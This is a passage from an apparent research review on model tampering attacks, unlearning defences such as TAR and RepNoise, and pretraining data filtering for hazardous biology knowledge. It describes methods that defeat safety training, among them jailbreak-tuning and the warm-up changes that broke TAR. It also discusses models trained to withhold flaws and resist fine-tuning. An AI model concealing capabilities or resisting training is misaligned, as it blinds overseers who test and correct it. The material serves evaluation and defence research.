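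This argument is reasonable for long attacks but much weaker for short ones. Protection that lasts a few hundred steps would defeat a 50-step test. The quick attacks that work well on password-locked models could therefore miss a capability that a model was actively protecting.

The post also includes caveats. Present methods for building resistance may be poor, in which case their failure shows little about what is possible. They also usually come after pretraining, while a model with aims of its own might develop resistance earlier. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with tiny models give this concern some support, since hiding a capability from the start made it harder to recover. According to the post, filtering the pretraining data produces much more persistent resistance, but leaving out documents probably couldn't create a model that resists on purpose. The argument also covers only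 supervised fine-tuning, not the many other kinds of training that developers use.

Commenters disagree about whether fine-tuning can always reverse the effects of earlier training. One starts from the conjecture that training approximates Bayesian learning, in which enough contrary evidence can undo any conclusion, and infers that suitable examples could reverse any change to a model. The commenter admits that this is an intuition and not a proof. Another objects that common training procedures behave more like a cooling material that settles into a crystal, so some changes may be impossible to reverse in practice.

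A more serious objection is that resistance might begin in an earlier phase of training. The commenter who made the Bayesian argument also suggests that a model could use reinforcement learning to establish a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Supervised fine-tuning might then fail to remove the behaviour unless the testers knew the trigger. Someone else questions how well established such manipulation is, because they have seen no source for it and had little success the one time they tried to produce it. If the first commenter is right, though, it wouldn't be enough to show that a model can't resist supervised fine-tuning while it is happening.

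Finke and colleagues' experiment is a more recent check on the post's argument. They trained a model to withhold difficult software flaws and to keep withholding them after further training. The model still identified the flaws in its private reasoning, so it hadn't lost the ability. After 384 steps of training on unrelated conversations, it still reported at most 14% of the difficult flaws, but its resistance had broken down by 512 steps. When trained on the task itself, the model resisted for two steps and broke down soon after, even though the training answers came from a weaker model that rarely found these flaws. Finke and colleagues built the resistance with most of these attacks in mind, and they expect that stronger ones might succeed.

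Testers therefore face a difficult choice of training material. A model that resists revealing a capability could still hide it after hundreds of training steps on unrelated text, such as O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia articles. Training on the dangerous subject is much more likely to overcome the resistance, but any improvement might then come from new learning rather than a hidden capability.

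## What a varied set of attacks covers and predicts

No single attack suits every model, so testers usually run several kinds. The attacks differ in how well they bring out hidden knowledge and in whether they could teach the model something new.

### Families of tampering

Most tampering attacks in recent studies belong to one of four families. The table describes them as Che and colleagues used them in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

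| Family | What the tester changes | Material | Could it teach the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing embeddings or activations | Temporary numbers only | 64 practice questions | Barely, though it can teach test-taking tricks |
| Pruning | Deletes 15% of the weights | No dangerous text | No |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Weights | Encyclopedia articles | Not the dangerous parts |
| Fine-tuning on relevant text | Weights | Biology papers, some harmless and some hazardous | Yes, if it runs long enough |

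Testers can disturb a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it first converts tokens, in the same way as they disturb the activations in later layers. Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the model's calculations. If a safeguard consists of many small adjustments, pruning could plausibly destroy it before destroying the underlying knowledge, and so restore the ability.

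A jump in score after pruning is good evidence of hidden knowledge, as was the jump that O'Brien and colleagues saw after training a model on Wikipedia articles.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta that scores 70% on WMDP-Bio. They applied eight unlearning methods to it and saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at successive stages of training) for each. One more TAR model, released by Tamirisa and colleagues, brought the total to 65 models.

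They ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks on these models. Each attack had to make the same change for every question, because an attack tailored to one question could have pushed the model towards the right letter whether or not the model knew the answer.

To compare the unlearning methods, they used a score that rewards lost biology knowledge and penalizes lost general ability:

unlearning score = [(B − B′) − (U − U′)] / (B − 0.25)

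B and B′ are the WMDP-Bio scores of the original and the unlearned model. U and U′ are their general ability, measured as a weighted average of three tests. Half the weight goes to MT-Bench, which tests written answers in conversation. A score of 1 means the unlearned model answers the biology questions at chance and has lost no general ability. For circuit breaking, B − B′ is 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44 and U − U′ is 0.01, so the score is 0.43/0.45, or about 0.96.

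The next table gives WMDP-Bio scores in percent for the checkpoint of each method with the highest unlearning score.

| Method | What the training does | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Worsens predictions on dangerous text and preserves them elsewhere | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
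| RMU | Misdirects the activations for dangerous text | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | Adds disturbed activations to RMU training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations for dangerous text resemble noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | Scrambles the processing of dangerous text | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
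| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Projects activations so that performance on dangerous text suffers | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

On five of the eight unlearned models, the best input attack added only one or two points. The best tampering attack added between 31 and 47 points to every model except TAR. Circuit breaking had the highest unlearning score, and prompts seemed to have almost no effect on it. But tampering brought it up to 66%, close to the original model's level, and completely reversed the unlearning in ELM.

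TAR's biology score stayed at 36% under tampering, but the model had lost much of its general ability, falling from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Che and colleagues therefore consider its robustness unremarkable. Losing general ability doesn't by itself make a model resist tampering, though, since GradDiff scored 1.3 on MT-Bench and tampering still raised its biology score to 67%.

The fine-tuning runs were short, though exactly how short is unclear. Che and colleagues write that all of them took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine runs in their list of settings used 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. This matters little for the main finding, because even the shortest run raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 points. That run took a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers, at most about 33,000 tokens. One step on so little harmless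 text could hardly have taught a model the answers to questions about hazardous biology, so the models almost certainly still had most of that knowledge.

The result for RMU is harder to interpret. The model's highest score after tampering was 57%, 14 points below the original model's. RMU may have erased some of the knowledge, or a longer attack might have brought back the rest.

### How much the attacks overlap

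Eleven failed attacks would be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability if each failed for a different reason. To see how far the results overlapped, Che and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the gains from 11 attacks on 65 models. This method finds patterns of gains that recur across the models and ranks them by how much of the variation they explain. The top three patterns explained 89% of the variation, compared with the roughly 27% (3/11) expected if the attacks were unrelated and equally variable. Che and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

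The 89% probably overstates the overlap. Fine-tuning gained more than 40 points on some models, while many input attacks gained almost nothing. Che and colleagues don't mention putting these gains on a common scale, and without that step, the attacks with large gains dominate the analysis. A few patterns could then explain most of the variation even if the smaller gains had little in common. Che and colleagues also gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores, so the result describes those models best.

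The correlations between pairs of attacks don't have this problem, because a correlation ignores the size of the gains. It is 1 when two attacks' gains rise and fall together perfectly across the models, and 0 when they show no such relation. The input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with each other and with input attacks. LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers resembled each other less than input attacks resembled disturbances to activations. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like the input attacks that don't use the model's internal signals.

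All five input attacks on the circuit-breaking model missed knowledge that fine-tuning then brought out. Because these attacks overlap, a tester who counted them as five independent failures would have become very confident, wrongly, that the model lacked the knowledge. After a few prompts have failed, trying a different family of attack is therefore more useful than trying another prompt. Running both LoRA and full fine-tuning also seems worthwhile, though they look like two versions of the same attack.

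These correlations describe the eleven attacks in the study. They can't reveal a blind spot that all eleven share.

### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

A developer who keeps the weights private mainly has to worry about prompts that the testers didn't think of. Tampering can help test for this risk because fine-tuning usually brings out at least as much capability as prompts do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks (LoRA and full fine-tuning) gained at least as much as the best of the five input attacks.

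Those five attacks were already public, so they are a fairly easy test of how well fine-tuning predicts unfamiliar attacks. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test, using a private attack whose method only the co-authors from the institute knew. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) argues that resistance to tampering should be a research priority for closed-weight models as well as open ones.

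Milder tampering attacks help forecast how much a model will gain from input attacks. Models that gained a lot from disturbed activations, pruning or harmless fine-tuning also tended to gain a lot from input attacks. Che and colleagues tried to forecast each model's gain from its most successful input attack, using the results of four other attacks. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, a modest improvement.

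The forecasts worked less well for a different test of dangerous biology, the institute's own. After Che and colleagues controlled for each model's WMDP-Bio score, the results of most tampering attacks were only weakly related to results on the institute's test. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were the exceptions. A tampering result on one test may therefore predict how well other attacks will do on that test without predicting much about other tasks.

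A developer can reasonably use the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. For the circuit-broken model, the developer would plan for 66% rather than the 28% reached with the best known prompt. This could greatly overestimate what prompts can do, but a developer making an inability argument needs the higher number anyway.

The estimate comes from a pattern in one set of experiments, and nobody has proved that prompts can't exceed it. The institute's private attack beat fine-tuning on five models. Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models are a larger exception, since five examples in the prompt recovered far more than their fine-tuning did. All 65 models also descend from the same 8-billion-weight model, and 64 of them come from eight training runs. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are likely to behave alike, so 64 successes out of 65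 are much weaker evidence than they would be if the models were unrelated.

In the table of unlearning methods, fine-tuning worked on seven of the eight models, so the evidence that it outdoes prompts comes mostly from models where it succeeded. To argue that a model lacks a capability because it passed, a developer needs evidence that fine-tuning is the stronger attack even on models where it fails. TAR is the only model in the table on which fine-tuning failed, and that model was badly damaged.

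In a smaller experiment on refusals, Che and colleagues ran similar attacks on nine versions of Llama, eight of which were trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to match or exceed the input attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether the gains from the two kinds of attack are correlated.

### Searching for the strongest attack

An attack can fail because the tester chose poor settings. For example, a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) that is too low barely changes the model, while one that is too high wrecks it. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for good settings. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine attacks. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, it tried 40 combinations of settings, with up to 1,024 training steps.

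One study measured how fully and convincingly models complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each pair of model and attack, it kept the most harmful result among the runs that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model, including five with extra training meant to strengthen their safeguards, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

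The most severe attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests and answers that all share the same manipulative framing. The strongest version, called competing objectives, uses a framing that gives the model a respectable-sounding reason to comply. This version produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for harmful LoRA, so a tester who left it out would usually have underestimated the danger only slightly.

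The attack on embeddings looked comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, but this may be partly because Hossain and colleagues didn't search for its best settings. Each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. A low score for this attack is therefore weaker evidence of resistance than a low score for fine-tuning.

A result can depend heavily on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak LoRA attack, which used at most 64 steps and training data that was 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, the tuning cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which would have looked like an impressive safeguard to a developer who ran only that attack. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 on every defended model in this experiment.

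Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and others that found a similar gap across the field. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack the defended models, even the best resist for only several hundred steps. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose and tune the attacks.

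A larger model was no safer in a preliminary test. Harmful LoRA training on 64 examples raised the harmfulness score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. More data also helped the attacker. When Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 in another experiment, the best scores rose from around 0.63 to around 0.7.

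All of these results concern models that refuse harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues didn't test models that lack dangerous knowledge. Across 48 pairs of models and attacks, changes in WMDP scores tended to follow changes in general knowledge, which were largely unrelated to changes in harmful compliance. The best attack for removing refusals may therefore not be the best one for recovering hidden biology knowledge.

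The 10% limit on lost general ability also makes more sense for testing refusals than for testing knowledge. Without the limit, the search could pick a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful help. For example, Qwen3-8B's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% under the attack settings that maximized its harmfulness. But a damaged model that answers far more biology questions correctly than chance must have some knowledge of biology, so a tester looking for hidden knowledge should keep that result.

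### Ways to score resistance

Che et al. and Hossain et al. both score a model by its worst result after attacks of limited size. Hossain et al. also report the average over malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how much an attacker would need to search. Qwen3-4B and its base version have similar worst scores (0.85 and 0.89), but their averages differ more (0.76 and 0.84).

A score taken after a fixed amount of tampering doesn't show how long the model resisted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) point out in *TAMPERTEST* that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one which fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. An evaluator can capture this difference by choosing a score that counts as dangerous and measuring the steps, examples or computing time an attacker needs to reach it. The result is easy to compare with the resources a real attacker might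 have, but it depends on the chosen score.

Dahlgren and Muhamed instead measure the area under a curve. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. At each test, they multiply its safety S(t), which is 1 minus its WMDP-Bio accuracy, by its capability C(t), its average accuracy on three general tests. Averaging this product over an attack of T steps gives the tamper resistance integral:

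TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

The printed formula has no 1/T, but the published scores, between 0.145 and 0.358, imply it. Multiplying the two quantities stops a useless model from scoring well just because it is safe, but it also lets a more capable model get a higher TRI without being more resistant.

Phi-3-Mini, an ordinary small Microsoft model without a special tampering defence, had the highest TRI of the eleven models. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen synthetic training data may have helped. A Llama model with a defence scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316. That gap means very little, since changing the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's TRI by about 0.02. Each test also had only 100 questions, so a single accuracy figure could easily be off by up to ten percentage points.

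The safety term also has the weakness of counting invalid answers as safe. A model that guesses should have a safety of about 0.75, but TAR averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the questions correctly. It was probably failing to give valid answers much of the time. TAR still came last overall because its capability was so low.

The different measures can disagree about which of two models is more resistant. Suppose that two hypothetical models have these WMDP-Bio scores, in percent, during the same attack:

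| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 65 |
| Model B | 25 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Both models keep a general capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety scores change linearly between tests. Model A's safety is 0.75 until step 400 and then falls to 0.35, so it averages 0.71 over the attack. Model B's safety drops to 0.55 within the first 100 steps and averages 0.57. Multiplying each average by 0.6 gives the TRI.

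| Measure | Model A | Model B | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 500 steps | 65% | 45% | B |
| Steps to reach 40% | about 438 | 75 | A |
| Steps to reach 50% | about 463 | not reached | B |
| TRI | 0.43 | 0.34 | A |

An attacker gets more out of model B with 300 steps, but more out of model A with 500. Raising the score that counts as dangerous from 40% to 50% also changes which model takes more steps to reach it. A developer could therefore make either model look better by choosing the measure after seeing the results, so testers should fix the number of steps and the dangerous score in advance and publish the whole curve.

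The curve may also hint at where the knowledge came from. Model A gains nothing for 400 steps and then 40 points in the next 100, which looks more like a safeguard failing than a model gradually learning biology. Testers could check this with a comparison model. Model B's early rise to 45% could be partial recovery, or the model may have learned to pick the longest option. Repeating the test without showing the options would help distinguish the two.

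## Safeguards that resist tampering while the capability remains

A model can withstand many tampering attacks and still retain all the knowledge its developer meant to remove. Safeguards added after pretraining are a kind of fine-tuning, so they probably produce the thin "wrappers" over existing capabilities that Jain and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on simple artificial tasks. A tampering test easily exposes a wrapper that is easy to remove, but it could miss the more durable kind that several research groups have tried to build.

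### How TAR trains a model against a simulated attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, starts with ordinary unlearning. For biology, they took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pushed its activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. This first safeguard doesn't need to resist tampering. The resistance comes from 750 rounds of further training, each with four steps:

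1. The software copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. It measures how confidently the attacked copy predicts the next word of hazardous text.
3. It calculates which small change to the copy's weights would make those predictions less confident.
4. It applies that change to the original model, along with a second change that protects performance on harmless text. Repeating this is the outer loop.

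In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is very unsure about hazardous text. L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as it did before the 750 rounds. The two λ values set the balance, and for biology they were 4 and 1.

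Step 4 relies on an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how each of the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack's total effect on the weights as fixed, so it assumes that a change that helps the copy also helps the original.

Tamirisa and colleagues first gave the outer loop a simpler goal, maximizing the attacker's prediction error. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They then switched to maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. With this goal, the model eventually learned to make the simulated attacker fail throughout its run.

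The objective doesn't require the model to lose its knowledge, though. It rewards any weights for which the model's predictions are uncertain after a short attack. Forgetting biology would satisfy it, but so would anything that disrupts the attacker's training.

The reported resistance was strong. The table gives percentages, and its last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. RMU is the unlearning method published with the WMDP benchmark.

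| Safeguard | General knowledge before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result matters more than the average, which can hide complete failures. If 22 of the 26 attacks had left the score at 28% and the other four had restored it to 70%, the average would still be below 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues do say that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA-style attacks and some unfamiliar learning rates.

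### What small changes to the attack did

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and the noise-based defence RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the published models and mostly kept to attacks that the inventors had said their defences could withstand.

Some of the changes were trivial. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks on TAR failed completely and that a third raised the WMDP-Bio score to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. The most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, not far below the undefended model's. RepNoise's original test code never shuffled the training data, so every run of an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, the most successful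 of five runs at the two higher learning rates left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

The RepNoise defence is sensitive to the random seed. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced it, reports that with one seed the defence survived three passes through the attack data, while with another the same learning rate defeated it in a single pass. The main paper leaves out averages over seeds because of this sensitivity. The seed can also change which defence looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores for RepNoise of about 16, 44 and 37 with three seeds under one attack, where lower is better. A rival defence called BECON scored between 24 and 28 each time, so RepNoise did better with the first seed and BECON did better with the other two.

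The most revealing change was a longer warm-up at the start of the attack. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's prediction error on TAR and saw it jump during the first few steps, when the calculated changes to the weights were extremely large. They suspect that these changes broke the model before it could learn anything. A warm-up can prevent this by starting the learning rate near zero and raising it gradually. One of the original attacks had 30 warm-up steps and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues used 100, then slowly lowered the learning rate for the rest of the run. The error fell smoothly, and the biology score largely returned every time.

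This looks like the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove by switching to entropy. The entropy objective worked against the attacks in the inner loop, but against other attacks TAR still seems to have relied partly on disrupting the start of fine-tuning. A standard, widely used training program also broke both defences more consistently than the inventors' own code did.

TAR's first public version showed the capability even without tampering. It scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio when the software compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answer from its full reply. A second version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

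Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned TAR on biology text whose content its training was supposed to preserve, and the WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. They argue that if a model has really lost some information, training on data without that information shouldn't bring it back. The principle is sound, but the TAR result doesn't firmly establish that the information was still there. The attack ran for 1,000 steps of 64 passages each, and that much general biology might teach a model some of the tested facts. Their RepNoise result is stronger evidence, because only 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions, and so few examples could hardly have taught it the answers.

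TAR also greatly reduced the model's general abilities. Che and colleagues found that the model's conversational ability had collapsed, and Qi and colleagues saw a notable drop in performance across a wider range of tasks than the original tests covered. Hossain and colleagues measured about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic subjects, versus about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

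### Testing on facts that the attacker never trained on

Training on harmless text can fail to break a well-protected safeguard, while training on the dangerous subject may teach the model the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid both problems by splitting a set of facts that unlearning was supposed to remove into two parts. The attacker fine-tunes the model on one part, and the tester then asks about the other. The facts have to be independent, so that the second part can't be inferred from the first.

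Deeb and Roger used birthdays in one of their datasets. Learning from an attacker that one person was born on 3 May doesn't help a model guess when someone else was born. So if the model starts giving the right birthdays for people who weren't in the attacker's data, those dates must already have been in its weights. Their other tests included the years of historical events and questions from MMLU and WMDP.

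For information that models had learned in pretraining, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the supposedly deleted knowledge was still there. For example, a model that originally answered 70% of four-option questions correctly would return to about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so this model would have recovered about 81% of its original accuracy above chance.

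The method can't completely rule out new learning, because fine-tuning on one half of a multiple-choice test can teach test-taking tricks that also help with the other half. A comparison model never trained on the subject helps here too, because any gain it makes on the second half must come from such tricks or from hidden connections between the facts.

Deeb and Roger also compared facts from pretraining with facts they had taught a model by fine-tuning shortly before trying to remove them. Unlearning seemed more robust on the recently taught facts. Many researchers test unlearning on invented facts because no model can know them beforehand. But a real model learns dangerous biology during pretraining, so a good result on invented facts probably overstates how well the method would remove that knowledge.

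Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They restored most of the hazardous capability of models treated with RMU by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples. They also restored it by deleting particular directions from the activations, which involves no training and so can't teach the model anything.

### Independent tests of newer defences

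*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of independent attack. Ordinary unlearning and safety training fail within dozens of steps. The review first circulated in 2025 and draws on studies up to that year, so the estimate isn't a new measurement.

The gap between this figure and the inventors' claims is also hard to judge, because Casper and colleagues give the claims in training examples, typically thousands or tens of thousands, but give the independent results in steps. With 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, which is well within the range that inventors report. Qi and colleagues' repeat runs are better evidence that the original tests were too easy, because they used the same attacks at the same length as those tests. The claims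 can also change. Qi and colleagues quote TAR's inventors as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps, while another version of the TAR paper claims only "hundreds of steps".

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer defences still work when the attacker keeps going. They reviewed fifteen methods, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and found two broad strategies. Some defences try to make harmful training ineffective. Others let the training work but make it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. One defence of the second kind, CTRAP, simulates a single step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word.

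They then applied each of six defences to four models and fine-tuned the results on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, going through the data three times. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

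These attacks ran for 3,375 steps with eight examples per step. Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for only 1,000 steps but used 64 examples per step, so they went through more than twice as much data. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

One defended model, Zephyr-7B with the VAA defence, withstood the attacks and never scored above 0.07 for harmfulness. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when small disturbances change its weights. The defence also reduced the model's general performance. Before any attack, it averaged 42.5% on four general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one seed and can't say whether a longer attack would have succeeded.

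A defence can also damage a model without making it resistant to tampering. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and attacked them with carefully tuned settings. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. For four others, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended average on both chat models tested.

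Both of these newer studies measured whether models comply with harmful requests, and neither tried to remove knowledge, so their results can't show how long a missing capability would stay missing. They do show how models trained to withhold material they had learned respond to tampering. The defended Zephyr would have passed a fairly long tampering test.

### Telling obstruction from ignorance

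A developer who wants to cite a pass in a safety case as evidence that a model lacks the capability should check that the model isn't broken. Testing its general ability before the attack can reveal existing damage, but defences like CTRAP are designed to cause damage during the attack. If the model's general ability collapses while testers fine-tune it, a low biology score afterwards doesn't show whether it had the capability beforehand. Testers should repeat such a run with gentler settings and not count it as a pass.

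A model may also be intact but hard to train. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, point out that TAR checks general ability only on the model before the simulated attack. A model that barely responded to any training could pass that check and would also recover very little dangerous knowledge. They saw something close to this in their own experiments. A model trained to give the same answers on harmless material after a simulated attack as before it recovered little of the removed knowledge, but it also learned new tasks less well than a model with plain unlearning.

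To fix this, they apply the same simulated attack to an undefended copy and use that copy as the baseline, so that the defence doesn't penalize ordinary learning. On average, this reduced recovery under harmful fine-tuning by about 30 points and slightly improved the learning of new tasks. The evidence comes from the method's inventors, and one of their two benchmarks consists of invented facts about fictional authors, a setting in which Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more effective than it is. Even if the method works as intended, it trains the model to suppress the knowledge selectively rather than removing it.

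Deeb and Roger's split can help distinguish these cases if testers also record how well the model learns the facts in the attacker's own data. An ignorant but healthy model should learn those facts much as it would learn any new material, and still fail on the rest. If the model can't learn even the facts it trains on, something is obstructing the training. Teaching it an unrelated harmless subject then shows whether the obstruction is general. In idealized form, the results would look like this:

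| Model | Facts in the attack data | Other facts on the subject | New harmless subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and ignorant | Learns them | Stays near chance | Learns it |
| Suppressed, and the attack works | Learns them | Recovers them | Learns it |
| Damaged or hard to train | Learns few | Stays near chance | Learns little |
| Obstructed only on the dangerous subject | Learns few | Stays near chance | Learns it |

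A tester who looks only at the other facts on the subject can't tell the ignorant model from the damaged or obstructed ones. The extra measurements rule out some false passes, but not all. A safeguard could conceivably let a model memorize the attacker's facts while still blocking the others, and that model would produce the same results as an ignorant one.

The last problem is that the developer may have trained the model against the same attacks that the testers use. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on many attacks that they hadn't used in training, but nearly all were variations on supervised fine-tuning, and the team added some over time as they found attacks that broke earlier versions. Because those attacks influenced the final model, its resistance to them is weaker evidence that it would resist an untried attack. Qi and colleagues compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings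 of safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, or indicate whether the safe is empty.

A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models have a hidden capability and 100 lack it. If an attack misses 20% of hidden capabilities, 180 of the 900 pass, along with 95 of the 100 that lack the capability. A model that passes therefore still has a 65% chance of having it. If developers have trained their models against that attack, it might miss 80% of hidden capabilities. Then 720 of the 900 would pass, along with the same 95, and a passing model would have an 88% chance of having the capability, barely below the 90% before testing.

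## Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

Unlearning starts from weights that already hold the dangerous knowledge and changes them only enough to change the model's answers, so the knowledge itself may remain. If the developer removes the documents on a subject before pretraining, the model never trains on them, and there should be no knowledge to suppress. The model can still learn the facts from documents the filter missed or work them out from general science, so the developer still has to test for them.

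In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on models that behave alike but were trained differently. They trained one model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both English and Korean text, until the two models' predictions were nearly identical. A third model started from random weights and was trained to copy the English-only model in the same way. Finally, they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps. The originally bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two learned it, at every learning rate they tried. They found the same pattern when they used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

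This result counts against unlearning methods that retrain a model's outputs. At best, such a method produces a perfect imitation of an ignorant model, and in this experiment even a perfect imitation left the ability in the weights. The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because Korean made up half of the training text and weapons biology makes up far less of the web.

### Building the filter

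O'Brien and colleagues began with 15,231 papers on the subject matter of WMDP-Bio. They used Llama 3.3 70B to list the technical terms in each paper and judge whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. They also required a term to be fairly specific to these papers and not common throughout biology. This produced the list of 6,178 terms, which ranges from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".

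The strong filter, which dropped every document with at least two of these terms, removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining set, or about 35 million. It also removed 9.36% of the documents for the annealing phase, a final 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked instructions. The weak filter treated the main set the same way but ran flagged annealing documents through a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier cleared many of them, so the weak filter removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. Using the classifier in both phases would have added less than 1% to the computation for training the model.

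On labelled test documents, the term list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the target subject. The classifier made mistakes too. The annealing documents that the weak filter removed included an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a report on oil prices and a discussion of how to protect software from reverse engineering.

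These false alarms matter less than missed documents when arguing that a model lacks a capability. The 98% is encouraging, but about nine in ten of the target documents in the test set were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. Dangerous facts on the web also appear in forum posts and lecture notes, and in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the training data, so nobody knows how much dangerous material the filters missed there.

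### Scores before any attack

The table gives the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models, in percent, on the two harder versions of WMDP-Bio and on general tests.

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

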